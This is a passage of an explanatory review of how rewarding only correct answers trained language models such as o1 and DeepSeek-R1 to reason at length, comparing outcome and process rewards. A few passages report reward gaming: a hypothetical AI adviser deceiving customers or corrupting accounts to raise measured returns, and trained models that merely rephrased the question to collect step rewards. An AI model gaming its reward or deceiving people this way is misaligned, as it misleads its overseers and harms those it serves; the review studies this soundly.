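# How rewarding only correct answers taught language models to reason at length, and who expected it

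## What was found, and the ideas needed to follow it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words of it, before it gives an answer. It tries an approach, checks it, and often drops it and starts again. The American company OpenAI released an early version of such a model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, DeepSeek-R1, and published its method. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. DeepSeek's central experiment scored only whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a simple layout. It did not score each step of the reasoning or use a search procedure built around the model, though many researchers had expected that one or the other would be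 necessary.

The finding consists of four claims. (a) With the right training, language models can gain from longer thinking. (b) Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, is the way to get that gain. (c) Rewarding the final answer is enough, without labels for individual steps or built-in search. (d) Long, self-correcting reasoning then arises without anyone teaching it, and accuracy rises smoothly with training compute and with test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering a question. It is consistent to accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a researcher in 2023 could have believed (a) and (b) but thought (c) hopeless.

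The two companies' publications support different parts of the list. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) supports (a), (b) and (d). It reports that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct its own mistakes, and it plots the model's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, against both kinds of compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both plots, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded, so the publication neither supports nor contradicts (c).

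The main evidence for (c) is the account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero in DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while its sibling, the released R1, was also trained with example responses and some learned reward models. In the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew steadily longer.

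### How a language model writes, and two ways to train it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so if it must answer at once, it can do very little computation on a hard problem. Writing intermediate steps first allows more computation and lets the model use its partial results in later steps.

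A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. It can continue a page of mathematics plausibly, but it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Researchers found in 2022 that they could get such models to produce a chain of thought by adding worked examples, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", to the prompt.

To go beyond prompting, developers train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and adjust the model to give each token in them a higher probability. The model learns by imitation, so the quality of the examples limits what it learns. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the solutions people write tend to leave out reflection and checking, so a model trained to copy them gets no examples of either.

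In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. If a simple check can score the attempts, the score is called a verifiable reward. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives two examples. A program can compare the model's answer to a sum with the known answer, or it can test the model's code, such as by checking whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. This method needs no example solutions, but it can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally.

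### The policy-gradient rule

The field calls the system in training a "policy", and the basic rule for turning scores into changes in the model's parameters is the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, explains it as a product of two things: the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more likely, and a number for how good that answer was. In the form that goes back to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992:

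change in parameters = α × (R − b) × ∇ log p(answer | question)

Here R is the reward and α is the step size. The last term is the direction in which the log-probability of the sampled answer rises fastest. The baseline b is the reward the model would typically earn on this question. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Subtracting b makes individual updates much less noisy without changing their average direction, provided b does not depend on the sampled answer. Lambert points out that noise is a particular problem when most rewards are either 0 or 1.

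Take the arithmetic question from the lecture: what is the sum of all the primes below 20? The right answer is 77. Suppose the model samples four answers:

- 77, which is correct
- 78, because it counted 1 as a prime
- 75, because it forgot 2
- 58, because it forgot 19

The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With their mean, 0.25, as the baseline, the correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. (The mean includes each answer's own reward. Lambert also gives a stricter version that leaves it out, and the weights then become +1 and −1/3, which are the same proportions on a slightly larger scale.)

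A toy model can illustrate the size of this update. It has only four adjustable scores, one per answer, which a standard formula (the softmax) converts into probabilities. All four answers start at 25%. One update with α = 1, averaged over the four samples, raises the correct answer to 30%. If the same four answers came up every time, a second update would raise it to 35%, and after ten updates it would be at 80%. A real model shares billions of parameters across all questions, so an update on this sum also changes how the model handles other problems. Training is meant to strengthen habits that carry over to those problems, such as listing the primes carefully.

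If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the baseline and the model would have learned nothing. Training therefore depends heavily on the model's strength at the start and on the choice of questions. DeepSeek drew 16 samples per question for R1-Zero, using an algorithm called GRPO that also compares each answer with the others in its group. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 16 samples will include a correct answer only about 15% of the time. If it solves the question 15% of the time, they will include one about 93% of the time.

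### One number for a long answer

A model might work through a longer problem in ten steps and, at step six, mistakenly write that 7 × 8 = 54. Steps seven to ten are correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so the final answer is wrong.

An outcome reward depends only on the result, so this solution earns 0. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on this problem, gives a formula in which the reward minus a baseline multiplies that entire sum, so the five correct opening steps lose probability along with the slip. A process reward scores individual steps, which identifies where the error is. It would give 1 to each of the first five steps and 0 to the sixth. The scores for the last four depend on how its designers treat valid work on a false premise.

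The credit-assignment problem is working out how much each part of an answer contributed to its success or failure. It gets harder as answers get longer, because a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens still receives a single number as its reward. A traditional remedy is a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that long reasoning makes this remedy less effective, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

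An outcome reward does carry information about steps once there are enough samples, although this example looks like a strong case for process rewards and many people took it as one. Suppose the model writes 100 solutions with the same five opening steps. Half of them contain the slip at step six, and the other half avoid it and reach the correct answer. The baseline is 0.5. The shared opening receives 50 pushes up and 50 equal pushes down, which cancel, while the slip receives only pushes down. The model learns roughly what a step label would have taught it, but needs 100 solutions instead of one labelled solution. Whether that is practical is an empirical question, and depends on how easy it is to generate and check solutions.

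The two kinds of reward also score repaired mistakes differently. Suppose the model writes 7 × 8 = 54, then writes "wait, that should be 56" in the next step and finishes correctly. The outcome reward is 1 because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward that marks every false step still counts the slip against the solution. An outcome reward therefore doesn't penalize the meandering, self-correcting style in claim (d), but it also doesn't penalize bad arguments that reach the right number by luck.

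### Counting right answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so there are several ways to measure how good it is, and papers often switch between them.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A majority vote samples many answers and returns the most common one. Reranking returns the sampled answer that a scoring model rates highest. The made-up example below has three problems, with five sampled answers to each.

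| Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Share correct | Majority vote | Any correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 77, 77, 58, 77, 78 | 60% | 77, right | yes |
| 12 | 15, 15, 12, 15, 9 | 20% | 15, wrong | yes |
| 40 | 36, 48, 36, 30, 36 | 0% | 36, wrong | no |

Pass@1 is the average of the shares, 27%. Majority vote gets one of the three problems right, or 33%, and pass@5 is 67%. Reranking can reach 67% if the scoring model picks out the single 12 in the middle row, but with a poor scoring model it can do worse than the vote. Pass@5 is the highest score any method of choosing among those five samples could achieve. It can't be used to answer questions, because computing it requires knowing the correct answer.

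Real results follow much the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its model scored 79.8% on pass@1, 86.7% with a majority vote and 90.0% on pass@64. But voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4% on a set of expert-level biology questions, as happens when enough problems resemble the middle row of the table.

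All of this sampling is test-time compute, and so is a longer chain of thought. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls both "inference-time scaling", but they work differently. A chain of thought is serial, so each step can use or correct the ones before it, while sampled answers are generated in parallel, independently of each other. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Brown describes the parallel methods as faster to return an answer but less efficient with compute. Brown's example of voting is Minerva, an earlier Google model for mathematics. Voting raised its score on the competition problems of the MATH test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the benefit flattened out before 100 samples.

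*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two approaches on a collection of 2024 competition problems. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, using fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem barely raised its score, even though the answers totaled about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On the AIME, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

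GPT-4o and R1 differ in much more than how they use their tokens, so comparing them is not a clean test of serial against parallel thinking. DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison because it shares R1's base model but lacks its long reasoning. It scored 39.2% on the same AIME, about half of R1's 79.8%.

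## 2021 to mid-2024: Training on correct answers brings small gains

By 2021 researchers had what DeepSeek's method would later need: problems with known answers, a program to check the answers, and models that could write out their working. Several groups combined these before mid-2024, and their models improved. But when a model had first learned from worked solutions, rewarding correct answers added only about three to seven percentage points, and the improvement stopped early.

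Most of these experiments tested models on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math word problems with human-written solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the team judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. But a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the worked solutions, solved only 20.6% of the test problems, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer without any working. Extrapolating from several model sizes, the team estimated that fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10^16 parameters to reach 80%, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

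Cobbe and colleagues blamed accumulating errors. Such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", they wrote, so a solution that goes wrong early rarely recovers. They added a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that the verifier rated highest. With this reranking, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to about 400 solutions and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly.

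In this design the answer labels trained only the verifier. The model that wrote the solutions learned nothing from them.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used answer labels to train the model that does the writing. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and ran this loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
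2. A program keeps the attempts whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program saves the successful attempts without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything saved.
5. The fine-tuned model starts again at step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

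The paper calls step 3 rationalization. In its example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint "grocery cart", the model reasons backward that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. Without this step, questions the model never solves stay out of the training data, so the model stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

The loop is a form of expert iteration and is close to the policy-gradient rule with the baseline b set to zero. In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, the solution that reaches 77 would get a weight of 1 and the three wrong ones a weight of 0, instead of +0.75 and −0.25. The model therefore learns to imitate its correct solutions without being directly trained to avoid the wrong ones.

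The results on GSM8K were poor in absolute terms. GPT-J solved 3.1% of the test problems with worked examples in its prompt, 10.1% after 36 rounds of the loop, and 10.7% after ten more rounds with rationalization. The loop did better on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. That almost matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times the size. But with five options per question, a guess is right 20% of the time, so the filter also lets through a lot of bad reasoning.

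GPT-J was a weak model, and the same recipe did far better with a stronger one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran a similar loop at DeepMind on a model with 70 billion parameters. They left out rationalization, sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept correct ones and repeated this for up to five rounds. Starting from a prompt with five worked examples, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.7% to 63.6%. (These figures, and most of the others in this section, are for a single answer, with the model taking its most probable token each time.)

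The DeepMind team also ran the loop on a model that had already imitated GSM8K's roughly 7,000 human-written training solutions, and its score rose from 58.9% to 65.0%. The two runs finished 1.4 points apart, although the model in the other run had seen only five worked solutions. Uesato and colleagues estimated that people need to write one to four tokens per question to label the answer, but hundreds to write a full solution.

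A year later, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to harder problems. Its method, ReST-EM, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and, separately, on 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. A solution earned 1 if its answer matched or its program passed the tests, and 0 otherwise. In each round, the model generated 32 solutions to every mathematics problem and 64 to every programming problem. ReST-EM kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them.

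Accuracy rose by about six points on both tests. On MATH, the largest model reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. More encouragingly, Singh and colleagues found that the larger model gained slightly more than the smaller one, reversing an earlier result on GSM8K. The models also learned more from their own correct solutions than from human ones, even when each set had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions.

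The two teams disagreed about how to find solutions to problems the model usually fails. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly instead of using rationalization, but this let in more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, which made the model worse. Singh and colleagues found the same problem with rationalization in preliminary trials, so they used random sampling instead.

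### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues wanted to know how often models reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. For each model, they had people read 200 solutions with correct final answers and mark any wrong steps. They called the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step the trace error rate.

An outcome reward gives full marks to one solution that the team picked as an especially bad case. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer.

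With majority voting over 96 samples, the model that started from a prompt and was trained on answer checks got 76.5% of answers right, and the model trained to imitate human solutions got 77.7%. But 19.8% of the first model's solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters marked it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

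The team also tested two less direct rewards. In one version, a verifier trained on final answers scored the 96 sampled solutions, and the model learned from the highest-scoring one. In the other, a process reward model, trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions, picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn. Starting from the imitation-tuned model, the results on GSM8K were:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, single answer |
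|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 58.9% |
| Final-answer check | 65.0% |
| Process reward model | 65.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 68.8% |

The best single-answer result came from a verifier trained only on final-answer labels. Its scores nevertheless agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suggested that the verifier learned to recognize sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer internally. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

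Training with such a verifier also reversed much of the decline in reasoning quality. For models trained from a prompt, with reranking at test time, it cut the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. The best models trained on human solutions or step labels had rates between 3% and 4%. So in 2022 there was fairly good evidence that step-level feedback made reasoning sounder, but only weak evidence that it led to more correct answers.

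### Online reinforcement learning: PPO and DeepSeekMath

All the training so far alternated between collecting a large batch of solutions and fine-tuning on it. In online reinforcement learning, the model is updated after each small batch, and the updated model produces the next one. Singh and colleagues had avoided this because it takes so much computation for very large models. The standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It raises or lowers each token's probability depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than a value network had predicted, and it limits how much one update can change any probability. Unlike expert iteration, PPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

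Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with expert iteration on Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The basic reward was +1 for a correct final answer. On GSM8K, imitation of the human solutions brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 41%. Expert iteration then took it to 48% and PPO to 44%. Without that imitation stage, the model solved 5% from a prompt, 31% after expert iteration and 32% after PPO. (The paper describes these starting models both as pretrained and as instruction-tuned, so they may not have been base models in the strict sense.)

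They also tried giving PPO more detailed rewards. Giving credit for intermediate steps that matched the reference solution lowered accuracy from 44% to 43%, perhaps because it penalized valid solutions that took different steps. Using a verifier's score raised accuracy to 46%, though its main effect was to speed up learning. Spreading that score over the steps brought no further gain.

The result surprised the team. In a spring 2024 podcast interview, available through Podchaser, Havrilla recalled assuming at the start that PPO would do best. Instead, every method levelled off at about the same performance, usually within 100,000 samples. PPO needed about 60,000, and expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds when it started from the imitation-tuned model. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models were barely exploring and kept producing the kinds of solution they already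 knew, whatever the algorithm or reward, so each algorithm was learning from much the same data. They called new techniques for "complex, rich exploration" fundamental to further progress.

DeepSeek's first attempt came out at about the same time. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unusually large amount of mathematics, including 120 billion tokens that they had filtered from the web. The base model scored 36.2% on MATH, above Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva. Fine-tuning on 776,000 worked examples raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.7%. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2%.

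That stage introduced GRPO, an algorithm that needs no value network and that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. The team used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce about 9 million samples, far more than PPO had needed to level off on Llama 2. Unlike in R1-Zero, a learned reward model scored the answers, although its training labels came from checking final answers. Responses could be at most 1,024 tokens long.

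Using a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, Shao and colleagues compared several ways to train:

- Fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled once, from the starting model, did worst.
- Sampling the solutions afresh from the current model did better.
- GRPO with one score per solution did better again.
- GRPO with a process reward model, which scored every step, did best.

This result favoured process rewards, which disagrees with what Havrilla and colleagues found, but the two studies scored steps differently. DeepSeek used a trained process reward model, while the step reward that did harm on Llama 2 checked for a match with one reference solution. DeepSeek also did not report GRPO with a direct answer check, the combination that produced R1-Zero a year later. Its runs with a direct answer check learned only from correct solutions, and its GRPO runs, which also learned from wrong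 ones, all used a learned reward model.

### Better odds on the same problems

Shao and colleagues also examined what reinforcement learning had changed by sampling many answers per problem from the model before and after training, on GSM8K and MATH. Majority-vote accuracy improved, but pass@k did not.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 20% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%. A majority vote over 64 samples will nearly always return the wrong answer, but at least one of the 64 is almost certain to be right, so pass@64 is already close to 100%. If training raises the right answer to 50% of samples, the vote becomes correct while pass@64 barely changes. Training could raise pass@64 noticeably only by making the model solve problems it had almost never solved before. Shao and colleagues took their result to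 mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its "fundamental capabilities".

The other studies only partly agree. ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, usually most at k = 1. Expert iteration raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's pass@96 from 72% to 80%. But the studies did not all measure from the same starting point, since PaLM 2 started as a pretrained model, while DeepSeek's model had already been extensively fine-tuned on worked solutions.

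Havrilla and colleagues showed that imitation itself can reduce pass@k. Between two and four passes through the human solutions, their 7-billion-parameter model's score with one answer rose from 36% to 41%, but its pass@96 fell from 76% to 72%. The model produced fewer distinct correct solutions the longer it imitated, so part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a recovery of lost variety. The clearest case is the larger Llama 2 model. When it was trained with reinforcement learning from a prompt, with no worked GSM8K solutions to imitate, its pass@96 rose from 27% to 83%, almost the same as the 84% it reached through imitation alone.

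### The evidence by mid-2024

| Study | Model | Had it imitated worked solutions first? | Test | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | no | GSM8K | 3.1% → 10.7% |
| Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind, 70B | no | GSM8K | 45.7% → 63.6% |
| Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind, 70B | yes | GSM8K | 58.9% → 65.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2-L | no | MATH | up about 6 points, to 41.9% |
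| Havrilla and colleagues, expert iteration | Llama 2, 7B | no | GSM8K | 5% → 31% |
| Havrilla and colleagues, expert iteration | Llama 2, 7B | yes | GSM8K | 41% → 48% |
| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeekMath, 7B | yes | MATH | 46.8% → 51.7% |

("B" stands for billions of parameters. The two DeepMind rows use the final-answer check, and the DeepSeekMath row uses a learned reward model.)

The large gains in the table are all on GSM8K and all went to models that started from a prompt. Even with these gains, Llama 2 scored lower than it did with imitation alone. For someone who had worked solutions to train on, answer-based training looked like a way to make a small improvement at the end. Reranking looked like a better use of effort. According to figures quoted by Havrilla and colleagues, reranking with a verifier had raised the largest GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 31% to 55% in 2021, without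 changing the model that wrote the solutions.

The evidence for claim (c), that rewarding the final answer is enough, was stronger than the claim's reputation suggested. At DeepMind, rewarding correct final answers had worked about as well as training models to imitate human solutions. Step-level rewards had failed to beat final-answer rewards in two of the three comparisons. The case for step-level rewards rested more on the quality of the reasoning and on reranking results for harder problems, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023.

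There was almost no evidence either way on claim (d), that long, self-correcting reasoning arises by itself. The solutions were short: GSM8K problems need at most eight steps, OpenAI's early models could write no more than 400 tokens, and DeepSeekMath's limit of 1,024 tokens was about an eighth of what R1 later used on an average competition problem. In STaR, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time, and otherwise it usually used fewer. Longer reasoning would have helped little on most of these problems, though a reader could reasonably have taken the results as a sign that answer rewards do not lengthen reasoning.

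Careful readers could also have noticed that each experiment lacked something different. DeepMind's used a large model and checked answers directly, but ran at most five rounds of expert iteration on school problems. ReST-EM used competition problems but effectively stopped after three rounds. The Llama 2 experiments used online reinforcement learning with a direct check, but on small models and easy questions. DeepSeekMath had a strong mathematical base model and many samples, but it began from 776,000 worked examples, used a learned reward model and cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. None of them trained a strong base model on hard problems, with room for thousands of tokens, using online reinforcement learning against a plain answer check for as long as accuracy kept rising.

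## 2022 to 2024: The case for rewarding each step of reasoning

While answer-based training was bringing small gains, other researchers argued for training models with process rewards, which score each step of reasoning, instead of rewards for the final answer. By the end of 2023 they had strong results on competition mathematics, but most came from choosing among finished solutions and few from training the model that writes them.

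### Why score the steps?

One argument for rewarding each step is that a single mark at the end of a long solution carries little information. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It then produces a fully correct solution about once in 1,024 attempts. A final-answer reward gives zero to the other 1,023, whether they went wrong at step one or step ten. If someone marked every step, the model could get the first step right after about two tries, then move on to the second, and finish after about 20 tries. With 20 steps, it would need about 40 tries, compared with roughly a million attempts using only a final-answer reward.

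This argument is strongest for problems the model almost never solves, and much weaker when the model often succeeds, as in the earlier example where half of the 100 solutions were correct.

Another argument is that wrong reasoning can lead to correct answers, as Uesato and colleagues had found at DeepMind. A final-answer reward strengthens the wrong steps along with the right ones, and the wrong steps may well fail on the next problem.

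Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, made a broader case that was not specific to mathematics. In what they called a process-based system, designers supervise the reasoning steps directly, after breaking the task into parts that people can understand. An outcome-based system is optimized end to end on its final results. Ought (2022), the research organization for which they wrote the essay, gave the example of an AI that advises a business. The outcome-based version learns from business returns to make the trades, product launches and hiring decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

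The worry is that a measured result is only a proxy for what people want. If the adviser can raise its measured returns by deceiving customers or corrupting the accounts, an outcome reward strengthens that behaviour, while a supervisor who examined the plan would reject it. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought such gaming could become catastrophic as systems grew more capable. A more immediate problem, they thought, was that long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research often provide no outcome to train on.

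The essay argued for how people should build AI, without predicting that outcome rewards would fail. It conceded that end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and it predicted strong pressure to make the same change in other fields.

### 800,000 human labels

The main experimental support came from OpenAI in May 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) compared a process reward model with an outcome reward model on problems from MATH. The outcome reward model was a verifier like those OpenAI had built in 2021, trained by checking final answers.

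A single model, the generator, wrote all the solutions. To make it, the team trained the GPT-4 base model on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then briefly on its own correct solutions to teach it to put each step on a new line. They did not train it further after that.

People then read the generator's solutions and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. These include 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the team evaluated the models on the remaining 500. The team favoured solutions that the process model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the model would have learned little from obvious errors.

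The team trained the process model on step labels only up to the first mistake. The two kinds of supervision therefore provide the same information for a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first error. To rank whole solutions, the team multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

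For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems, and each scoring model picked the one it scored highest. The team also tested both scoring models on recent advanced school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and on two mathematics contests, with 100 solutions per question.

| Method of choosing an answer | MATH, 500 problems | Recent exams and contests, 234 questions |
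|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. But the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and lacked the convincing wrong solutions that had been deliberately chosen for the process model. To control for these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained small scoring models on the same solutions and varied only the type of label. These models were pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute, and the team used the large process model in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large process model also worked better than final-answer checks. The team attributed this to such checks accepting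 solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

This is good evidence that step labels make a better scoring model, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the scores. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread because it describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". OpenAI used the human labels to train the scoring model. The paper deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning of the generator, which it calls a natural next step.

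The difference matters because a fixed generator never adapts to the scoring model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, every update shifts the generator towards whatever the scoring model rates highly, including bad steps. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) still describes direct reliance on process reward models as problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that these models bring back the opportunities for gaming that answer checks had removed. DeepSeek's trial of process rewards for R1 also failed.

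The scoring rule also penalizes a solution for a mistake even if a later step corrects it, as process rewards tend to do. This hardly matters when ranking short, tidy solutions, but using the rule as a training reward would discourage the self-correcting style that R1-Zero later developed.

OpenAI also presented the result as good news for safety. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an "alignment tax". In this case the tax was negative, because the method that rewarded human-approved reasoning also got more answers right. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

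### Estimating a step's value without human labels

Few groups could pay for 800,000 labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a second model, the completer, finish the solution from that step several times, with each attempt called a rollout.

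Suppose the completer is given the solution that goes wrong at step six with 7 × 8 = 54. It writes eight endings from the end of step five, and six reach the right answer, so the estimated value of step five is 6/8, or 0.75. From the end of step six, only one of eight endings corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, so the estimated value of step six is 1/8, or 0.125. The drop shows where the solution went wrong without a person having to read it.

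These fractions are the paper's "soft" estimates. Its "hard" estimate is 1 if any ending succeeds and 0 otherwise, so step six would count as good because of one lucky recovery. If each ending has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding, a bad step passes the hard test 41% of the time with four endings, 66% with eight and 99% with 32. The team saw the same tendency when they checked 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate with four endings and less accurate with more endings. The team still trained on hard labels, using eight endings from a smaller completer, because hard labels were simpler to use and the resulting scoring models performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

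The method helped most in reranking. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the process model got 44.5% on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. In the team's tests on MATH, it also beat a process model trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because their dataset was four times larger and because PRM800K's labels described GPT-4's mistakes rather than those of the open models whose solutions were being ranked.

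Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they also used the scores for reinforcement learning. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, giving a reward after every step. The results for the stronger one, Mistral-7B, were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| One round of fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
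| PPO with the process reward model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards improved accuracy by about two points over rewards from the outcome model. The comparison did not include PPO with a direct answer check, so it shows only that one learned scoring model was better than another. Reranking with the process model beat a majority vote on the MATH problems before reinforcement learning, by 37.3% to 35.1%, but lost to it afterwards, by 41.1% to 42.3%. The team concluded that the scoring model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved generator.

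Every label in *Math-Shepherd* ultimately comes from checking final answers. The method uses those checks to score each step, which addresses the weak-signal argument but loses much of the benefit described in the other two. In DeepMind's face-mask problem, the false step led straight to the correct answer, so rollouts from it would probably give it a high value, even though a human labeller would mark it wrong.

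### Rewarding progress

In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported a larger benefit in *Rewarding Progress*. They noted that earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They argued that those rewards measured the wrong thing, because a value such as 0.75 mixes the merit of the latest step with that of everything before it. They proposed rewarding each step for its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of success. In the example above, the slip at step six earns 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625.

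Suppose a model has a 0.75 chance of success and restates the question, which doesn't change that chance. The step earns 0.75 if the reward is the value and nothing if the reward is progress. A model rewarded for value can earn another 0.75 each time it restates the question. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on values computed with a strong model, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

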